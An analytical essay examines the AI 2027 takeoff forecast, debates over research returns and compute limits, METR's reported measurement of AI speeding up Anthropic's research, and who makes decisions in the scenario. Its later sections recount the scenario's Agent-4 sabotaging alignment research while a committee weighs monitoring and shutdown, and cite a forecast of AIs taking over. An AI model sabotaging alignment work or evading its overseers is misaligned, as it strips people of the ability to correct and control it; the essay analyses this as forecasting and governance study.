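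A fixed stock of chips could also limit how much new algorithms help. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If future discoveries follow this pattern, a company that can't enlarge its training runs would gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues point out a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies may have found improvements that worked at large scale because they were rapidly enlarging their models and had good reason to look for them. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would look for other kinds of improvements, though nobody knows how many they would find.

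In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that individual researchers matter a lot even when chips are scarce. They cite their friends' estimate of a roughly sixfold gap between a company's best and median researchers, and the enormous sums that AI companies pay for the best. Greenblatt goes further, guessing that the best employee gets ten times as much out of a given amount of computing as the median one. An SIAR's lead over the best employee is that tenfold gap applied twice, so it might get a hundred times as much as the best employee does.

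Among the people AI companies hire, more skilled researchers do seem to get more out of the same chips, but raising the multiplier from 25 to 250 requires this to continue far beyond the human range. If the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) were as clever as its definition requires, but experiments still took so long that research went no faster than with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the takeoff would last about five years.

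### Discoveries that get harder

The returns parameter, r, compares how fast AI research gets harder with how fast the AIs doing it get better.

Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AIs doing it are 2^r times as productive. It therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
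|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 months | 6 days | less than a day |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company buys no more chips, and when r is below 1, progress slows. If r were only slightly above 1, the acceleration would be gradual and spread over many years, so the one-year takeoff forecast depends on r being well above 1 for most of the takeoff.

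Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of r is 4. Tom Davidson, an economic modeller whose formula they borrowed, estimated 2 in 2022 and had lowered his estimate to 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that experiments need. Even if r started above 1, Erdil and Barnett expected it to fall below 1 soon after an intelligence explosion began, leaving software less than ten times more efficient in total.

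The newest estimates of r are much closer to 1 than to 4. Tadepalli divides the recent growth in AI's efficiency by the growth in research staff and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple, which gives an r of 1. The older estimates that Tadepalli collects have central values ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

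With r so close to 1, small errors determine the outcome. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but that share is 0% among the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of that growth rate in Tadepalli's sources differ by a factor of more than ten. With inputs this uncertain, Tadepalli is right to warn against reading the 49% as a probability.

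Researchers usually estimate r by asking how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland think such estimates leave out the most important kind of progress, which is new methods doing things that old ones couldn't do with any amount of computing power. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who would never play as well as the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they think doubling is not enough.

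They have a point that an efficiency figure based on tasks old systems could already do will miss some of what is new. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the possibility that superhuman research taste could drive an explosion, and research taste is the main driver of the AI 2027 takeoff. But the model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including that would lower the chance of an explosion. The figure of 1.07 may be too low, but that isn't enough to establish a figure of 4.

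The figure of 4 for r depends on the guess that humans would need 5 years to get from a median AI researcher to an SAR. If they needed 10 years, r would be about 2.3. At 25 years, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% interval, r would be about 1.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore give a small probability to a world much like the one their critics describe, and that possibility produces much of the long tail in their forecast.

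Even a high r has to fall eventually, because software can improve only so far on a given chip. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, and so can get at most twice as fast. Estimates of the overall limit vary enormously. The default limit in GATE, Epoch's economic model, is 10,000 times today's software efficiency, while Davidson's is a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low.

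Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that self-sustaining feedback would require each extra point on the index to raise research effort by 15%, and recent models have managed 9% at most. They think the effect is growing. The result concerns AIs that still fall short of a superhuman coder, so it can't rule out a fast takeoff after one arrives. But the evidence from AI so far doesn't support an r well above 1.

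### One guess on top of another

Much of the forecast's evidence comes from very small surveys. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* praises the work but argues that most of its guesses depend on one another in sequence, with few independent checks, so the result deserves less confidence than any single step. If five independent guesses each had an 80% chance of being roughly right, the chance that all five were would be only 33%.

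Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge much of this. They say they are uncertain about the multipliers and had no time to model growth in computing power for training and experiments, or for each of them to estimate every input. The result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's. In a December 2025 disclaimer, they defend their reliance on intuition as unavoidable.

That is a fair defence of making a forecast at all, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. Entering each multiplier as a single figure makes the published interval too narrow. The errors could make the forecast too fast or too slow, and some may cancel out. Greenblatt, for example, thinks the multipliers are too high but the human-only times somewhat too long. Overall, he expects a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. A one-year estimate can also be too short by decades but too long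 by at most a year, which leaves more room for error on the slow side.

Big projects also tend to run late. The post's author cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a reasonable criticism to the extent that the team's forecasts resemble plans, because people usually underestimate how long their plans will take. Another member of the team answered that three years earlier he had expected human-level AI around 2060 and now expected it around 2031, so adding time for delays would have made him more wrong. But his example is about when powerful AI would arrive, and nobody has a record of predicting how long a takeoff lasts, because there hasn't been one.

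### How much each assumption matters

The hand formula shows how each objection would change the length of the takeoff. The second column gives that length when one thing changes and everything else stays at Kokotajlo and Lifland's central values. The baseline is ten months rather than thirteen because the formula leaves out uncertainty.

| Change | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
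| Multiplier never rises above 1,000 | 10 months |
| Superhuman coder's multiplier is 2 instead of 5 | 1.2 years |
| Every multiplier is half as large | 1.7 years |
| Multiplier never rises above 100 | 1.7 years |
| Humans need 10 years, not 5, to get from a median AI researcher to an SAR (r of about 2.3) | 2.3 years |
| Humans need 20 years, not 4, to get from SC to SAR | 2.4 years |
| Multiplier stays at 25 after SAR | 5 years |
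| Multiplier stays at 5 throughout | 24 years |
| Humans need 25 years, not 5, to get from a median AI researcher to an SAR (r of about 1.3) | 37 years |

The most eye-catching numbers in the forecast have the least effect on the takeoff's length. Stopping the multiplier's rise at 1,000 instead of 2,000, a figure many readers balk at, would add only about three days. Even a ceiling of 100, as in the example with 200 activities, would leave a takeoff of less than two years. The multiplier for a superhuman coder isn't decisive either, if AI researchers follow and speed up progress further. The multiplier would stay at 5 only if automating research judgement added nothing to the speedup from automating coding, which is hard to believe.

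The most important assumption is that AI keeps getting better at research, far beyond the best humans, faster than the research gets harder. The forecast relies on this to estimate that humans alone would need only 19 years for one step and 95 for the next, and to let the multiplier climb past 25. The evidence for it is a guess of 5 years and a survey of eight people about differences between human colleagues. Most of the other objections add only months if the assumption holds, but without it the takeoff takes at least several years on the same chips.

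The table leaves out new hardware, which makes little difference to a takeoff of ten months but is unrealistic for one of five years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year, which would multiply it nearly 400 times in five years. That growth could slow, as local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But unless growth nearly stopped, the new chips would allow larger training runs and more experiments, so the longest times in the table are probably too long.

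## Do the authors' later models and the measured speed-ups still point to a year?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's team published a new model that includes the growth in chips, which their takeoff supplement had left out. In the new model, a takeoff of about a year was still quite possible but no longer the central estimate. In November 2026, METR reported on eleven weeks it had spent studying Anthropic's research from the inside. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within days, the AI 2027 authors brought their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

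### One model instead of two

The AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model to replace both the timelines and takeoff models behind AI 2027. The new model is a single simulation that runs from the 2010s to superintelligence and shows how computing power, human researchers and AI assistance produce better software. The authors use the historical record to estimate how quickly research gets harder.

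The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than a superhuman coder (SC), which must also be far faster and more numerous than the people it replaces. The authors estimate when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete. They adjust the trend down because investment can't keep growing at its current rate, and up because AI speeds up research. They then guess how long the tasks would have to be before AI could do all of a company's coding.

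In the second stage, AI does the coding but people still have better research taste. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Lifland told AXRP that in the model, as he remembered it, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold. The company would still have the same chips and no better idea of what to run on them. Gains from better taste don't run out as early, because an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of every experiment.

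The third stage is the intelligence explosion, and its course depends on how two quantities compare. Lifland calls them M and beta. When software becomes ten times more efficient, the AI's improved taste multiplies the value of its research by 10 to the power M. To get that tenfold gain, the company must multiply its accumulated research by 10 to the power beta. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the AI's research three times as valuable, but the next tenfold gain requires five times as much accumulated research. The problems are then getting harder faster than the AI is improving, so progress slows unless the company adds chips. If the research instead became five times as valuable and the next gain required three times as much accumulated research, progress would accelerate without new chips.

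The authors estimate M in two steps. First, they ask people at AI companies how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, much as they did for the supplement. Then they look at how quickly AI has gone from median to top human performance in other fields, and assume research taste will improve at a similar pace. This second step is new and accounts for most of the difference between the old takeoff forecast and the new one. It is better evidence than a guess about how many years humans would need, but it depends on research taste being like the skills AI has already mastered.

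### A later start

The new model's most widely reported result is about when the takeoff starts, not how long it lasts. With Lifland's central parameters, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old timelines model predicted January 2027 if the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if it grows exponentially.

About two years of the five-year difference come from the new model having AI speed up research less before coding is fully automated. In the old model, an AI that made researchers twice as productive also made software improve twice as fast indefinitely, even as the easy discoveries ran out. The AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was assuming this. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The rest of the difference comes from three changes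 that each added about a year: the new model assumes slower growth in chips and staff, includes the computing power that experiments need, and changes other parameters.

None of this makes the takeoff longer. The takeoff supplement didn't contain the mistake about diminishing returns, because its estimates of how long humans alone would take already allowed for research getting harder.

### A longer takeoff

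The takeoff forecast became slower for separate reasons. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take about eight months and the third about six. In the new model's central case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first took a year, the second would take just over fourteen months and the third about seventeen.

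This is equivalent to lowering the returns parameter r from a little over 2 to about 0.8, which brings the authors much closer to their critics. They are very uncertain, though. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% the feedback is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model.

A takeoff continues when r falls below 1 because the simulated company keeps buying chips and improving its coding. The new chips make extremely long takeoffs less likely, and weaker feedback makes very short ones less likely. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median, measured from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). That chance was 50% by definition in the old model, so it fell by only about a quarter.

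Lifland's published probabilities start from the automated coder, which arrives before the superhuman coder, so they cover a somewhat longer period.

| Automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

The model's own median takeoff is more than three years. Lifland moved a good deal of probability to shorter takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, manufacturing and the rest of the economy, which he thinks could matter within a year or so. A company with almost unlimited AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are judgements added to the model, and they bring his median below three years.

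Lifland told the AXRP podcast that his median estimate for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten years. The episode came out in August 2026, but he recorded it before the team's April update, so the estimate reflects his thinking from early that year.

Kokotajlo started from the model's results under his own parameters, then shifted probability toward faster takeoffs and drew the final distribution by eye. He considered the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. He also doubted one of its central features, that an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. He argued that if coding isn't automated until the late 2030s, companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast. This conflicts with the supplement's reasoning that a takeoff beginning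 in 2035 would probably be slower.

### Two small updates and a large one

The team's forecasts changed three times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly but changed their method. METR's task lengths had become hard to use because nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the part above 1. If AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast, and the 0.5 above 1 doubled every six months, programmers would be 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year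 and 5 times after eighteen months.

The August model also addresses Amdahl's law, at least for coding. The AI Futures Project represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the project considers unrealistic. The curve therefore assumes that AI eventually does all the coding.

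Uplift is more natural to extrapolate than task length, but it has become harder to measure. A proper test compares programmers working with AI to those working without it, but almost nobody is willing to give up AI any more, as Daniel Filan, then a METR employee, told Lifland on AXRP. Most of the remaining evidence comes from benchmarks, companies' own statistics and people's impressions of their own speed.

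The November update was much larger, and METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for it.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published the report on November 5, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to training and computing data, results from unreleased models and interviews with researchers.

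The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also describes this as two years of progress in one. Allowing for weaknesses in the index, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

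Much of the evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. That reading is much harder to argue for when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not find a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times.

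METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though Infobae notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. The attribution matters more for the takeoff than the doubling does, because a company might also speed up by hiring more people or having a good year.

Readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many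 of METR's conclusions, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

METR named weaknesses that could make its estimate too high. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress may be faster on these than on everything else. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. However, according to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended parts of the takeoff forecast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

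### Faster workers and a faster company

METR's doubling is much smaller than the gains Anthropic's employees report for themselves. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain in productivity isn't the same as a company-wide speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland had made a similar distinction when they estimated that a hundredfold speed-up in coding would make research only 5 times faster.

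In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is a share of the work, and converting it to a speed-up requires knowing how long the rest takes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and changed nothing else, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times faster. The speed-up would be larger if Claude also sped up the other 74%, and smaller if researchers could have done the tasks it leads almost as quickly themselves.

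OpenAI's best-known figure is its target date of March 2028 for an AI researcher. The company says it is "making strong progress" toward that target, according to The Indian Express. Meeting it would show what the AI could do, but not how much the AI had sped up the company's work.

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring the feedback directly, and they found that AI's help fell short of what would sustain acceleration without outside input. METR's result doesn't contradict theirs, because a company can move twice as fast as before without that being enough to double its speed again.

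### Is Anthropic ahead of the scenario?

In AI 2027, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026 and 4 times faster in March 2027. For much of 2026, the actual speed-up seemed to lag well behind. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own grading, AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction, but revenue measures demand for AI rather than the speed of research.

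The team now thinks the scenario was too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives the factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's models, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

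The 1.7 is harder to compare with the scenario because METR's estimate covers all of Anthropic's progress, including the part that comes from more chips, while the scenario's 1.5 and 4 apply only to algorithms. When the scenario reaches 4 in March 2027, the authors say overall AI progress is roughly twice as fast. By that conversion, Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was close to where OpenBrain would be the following spring, which fits the five-month lead.

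A simple average gives a different answer. If half of progress comes from algorithms improving 4 times as fast and half from chips improving at the usual rate, overall progress is 2.5 times as fast. By the same method, an overall speed-up of 1.7 would mean algorithms were improving 2.4 times as fast. The scenario reaches that level in the second half of 2026, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule.

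METR's uncertainty is much larger than this disagreement. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, its contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.6. By the simple average, the low end would put Anthropic at OpenBrain's early 2026 level, and the high end would put it slightly above OpenBrain's March 2027 level.

The 1.7 figure may also be too low, because progress might have slowed without AI. The progress multiplier compares work with and without AI on the same problems, but METR compared Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, when there were easier discoveries left to make. On the other hand, Anthropic has been growing fast, and the multiplier doesn't count gains from extra chips or staff. METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI is meant to separate out influences like these, but it is the least certain part of the calculation.

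The measurements show that AI has made a serious difference to AI research, unless METR and Anthropic are both badly wrong. They support the scenario's general course up to 2026 much better than the 17% figure did. They also suggest that the new model's largest correction, the two years it added for AI's weaker effect before full coding automation, may be too large.

### The new 2027 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a comment of his quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. This is a lower bar than artificial superintelligence, which has to be much better than the experts.

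Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
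| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's internal data. Several methods leave out further acceleration from AI, and including it would bring their dates forward. When the authors also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the selected simulations. They published within a week of METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also tried to work out why their previous model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

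Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress and thinks AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Most of these people were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

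The new dates also imply a fast takeoff. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, and there is roughly an even chance that AI surpasses human experts at nearly everything by the end of that year, the authors must expect a good chance that only months separate the two, although METR didn't measure that interval.

In the model, early starts tend to go with fast takeoffs. Among the December 2025 simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had feedback stronger than in AI 2027, about twice the share among all simulations. Some of that link comes from the model's structure, since whatever makes AI research respond strongly to automation before coding is fully automated also does so afterwards. Some comes from the authors' assumption that fast improvement in coding goes with fast improvement in research taste. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's figures therefore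 makes a fast takeoff more likely, but through a correlation that Kokotajlo himself had questioned.

One of the authors' other methods, a simple model by Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The critics dispute that condition.

### Where the measurements stop

Anthropic's researchers still run the research, and they told METR that progress comes mainly from people working with AI's help rather than from AI working on its own. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. Anthropic's present speed therefore comes from human research taste combined with a lot of AI labour. In the takeoff forecast, by contrast, most of the speed after the superhuman coder comes from AI's own taste.

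The benchmarks behind METR's estimate are poorly suited to detecting research taste. Whoever specifies a task well enough to mark the answer has already decided that the task is worth doing, and making that decision well is much of research taste. An AI could therefore reach the top of an index built on these benchmarks and still choose bad experiments, or have excellent taste that the index doesn't register.

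METR considered what might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This mildly supports the one-year forecast, which depends on a shortage of chips not slowing research too much. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the study and that it has no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it, according to thezvi. An obstacle that doesn't hold back research at twice the speed might also do so at 25 times the speed. A company running experiments at today's pace has no reason to find out how long it would wait for chips if its researchers thought thirty times faster.

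In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speeds in the following year, and that arguments over how to model the takeoff mattered more than better parameter values. He has so far been mostly right about the lack of evidence on takeoff speeds, although METR's report was a large surprise about how much AI was already speeding up research.

Lifland told AXRP that the most important parameter for a fast takeoff is how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. He suggested testing how well AIs predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. Repeating such tests on successive models could replace the assumption that taste will improve the way other skills have. The results would be most useful for forecasting progress up to the level of the best human researchers, when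 the forecast has research going 25 times faster. They would be less useful for the rise from 25 to 2,000 times, which depends on AI with better taste than anyone who could set the test.

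## Who decides what in the scenario, and when?

OpenBrain's executives and the White House make nearly all the important American decisions during AI 2027's takeoff. From March to September 2027, they decide separately and mostly in secret. In October, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak, and the two groups begin making decisions together through the Oversight Committee, whose 6–4 vote determines which ending follows. Congress and foreign governments react to the leak but have no vote on the committee.

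The AI Futures Project wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and explored many other versions as it did so. The chronology therefore shows only whom the five authors expect to take part in the decisions.

| 2027 | Choice | Who made it | Who knew | Who had no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Keep Agent-3 in-house | OpenBrain | A small group of staff and officials, the President and his advisers, Chinese intelligence | Congress, courts, allies, the public |
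| July | Don't slow OpenBrain with regulation | The President | OpenBrain and the rivals that had asked for regulation | Congress, courts, allies |
| August | Race China and draw up emergency plans | The White House | Defence, intelligence and diplomatic officials, and OpenBrain for part of it | Congress, courts, allies, the public |
| September | Keep running Agent-4 despite the safety team's warning | OpenBrain's leaders | OpenBrain's safety team | Apparently everyone outside the company |
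| October | Set up the Oversight Committee | The White House, through its contract with OpenBrain | Everyone, from a public announcement | Congress, courts, allies |
| October | Keep using Agent-4, or slow down | The Oversight Committee, 6–4 | The public knows about Agent-4 from the leak | Congress, courts, allies, rival companies |

### The first 250 people

Few people know the full capabilities of OpenBrain's models when the takeoff begins. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, the model before Agent-3, and only about 250 authorised people know everything it can do. Of these, 200 work at OpenBrain, including ten executives, 140 researchers who make the models more capable, and ten who work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. The other 50 are officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the federal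 cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute. The list includes no legislators, judges or diplomats. Several Chinese spies are also inside the project, so the Chinese government knows more about OpenBrain's best models than Congress or the British government does.

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February because it regards the executive branch as the only body that could stop it. In a footnote, AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. A cabinet member raises the idea of nationalising the company, but the President listens to advisers from the technology industry, who argue that this would ruin a valuable asset. He settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. China steals Agent-2 before the new terms can make a difference, and the White House then adds military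 and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house without a vote or dramatic meeting. The company has already held back Agent-2, and by April its staff assume that Agent-3 will also stay inside the company for the foreseeable future, so they put less work into preventing misuse by customers.

The decision also leaves Britain without access to the model. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI safety institute before deploying them, but the agreement covered only deployment outside the company, so it doesn't apply to a model OpenBrain uses only for its own research. The European Union is also behind because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there.

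In May, the defence contract starts to require a security clearance for anyone working on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their places, as do employees sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. From June, OpenBrain's leaders increasingly ask Agent-3 for strategic advice, including on how to manage the company's relationship with the government.

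### July and August

OpenBrain's American competitors are the first outsiders to try to change its course. In July they release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Seeing that they are losing, they push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support, and the attempt fails. AI 2027 doesn't describe a bill or a vote in Congress.

OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has built artificial general intelligence, and releases a smaller, cheaper model called Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators get the model a week before the public does. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for making one. OpenBrain releases it anyway, but runs it only on the company's own servers, where its safeguards are very hard to get around.

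The release of Agent-3-mini gives people without inside access their first good look at what OpenBrain can do, though the model is weaker than Agent-3 and OpenBrain is about to build Agent-4. Many dislike what they see, and in the story's polling, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

By August, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research about 25 times, and the White House has begun to take superintelligence seriously. The President asks whether the AIs are on America's side and whether the military can safely connect them to its command systems. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. He appears to have no independent way to check this except through the few officials already inside the project.

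The administration knows that AI is unpopular, but it decides to race because it expects to lose catastrophically to China if it slows down. It tightens restrictions on chip exports, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance. It also gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3 to win goodwill in case of a conflict, but nobody asks them whether the race should continue.

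Officials also prepare for things going wrong:

- If America's lead is in danger, the government could take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- As a last resort, the Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centres.
- A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.
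- Diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty for AI. China wants one, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

### The leak and the committee

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. The team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until more is known. OpenBrain's leaders take the request seriously but keep Agent-4 running, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese AI company, is only two months behind. By this point, Agent-4 also handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

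In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. Allied governments discover that the Americans had been placating them with obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

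Even before the leak, the speed of AI progress had repeatedly surprised the White House, which worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful and that the company's aims might diverge from the country's. After the leak, the White House responds to these worries and the public anger by taking more control of the company.

In October 2027, the government creates the Oversight Committee by amending a Defense Department contract with OpenBrain. The department had been buying cyber, data-analysis and research services from the company since late 2026 under a flexible agreement called an Other Transaction. The two sides announced the agreement at the time, though OpenBrain didn't draw attention to it. The committee manages the company jointly, with several government employees serving alongside OpenBrain's leaders. Congress passes no law to set it up. AI 2027 specifies this type of contract to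 make the story concrete, not as a confident prediction that a real government would use it.

The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after employees protest. It tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established needed oversight.

### Six votes to four

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. They want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last moment. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: Agent-4 gets more safety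 training and closer monitoring, while work continues at almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 doesn't name the voters or explain how the company and government members divided, but two people changing their minds would turn one result into the other. The executives and senior defence officials who vote also stand to lose a good deal of power if the research slows.

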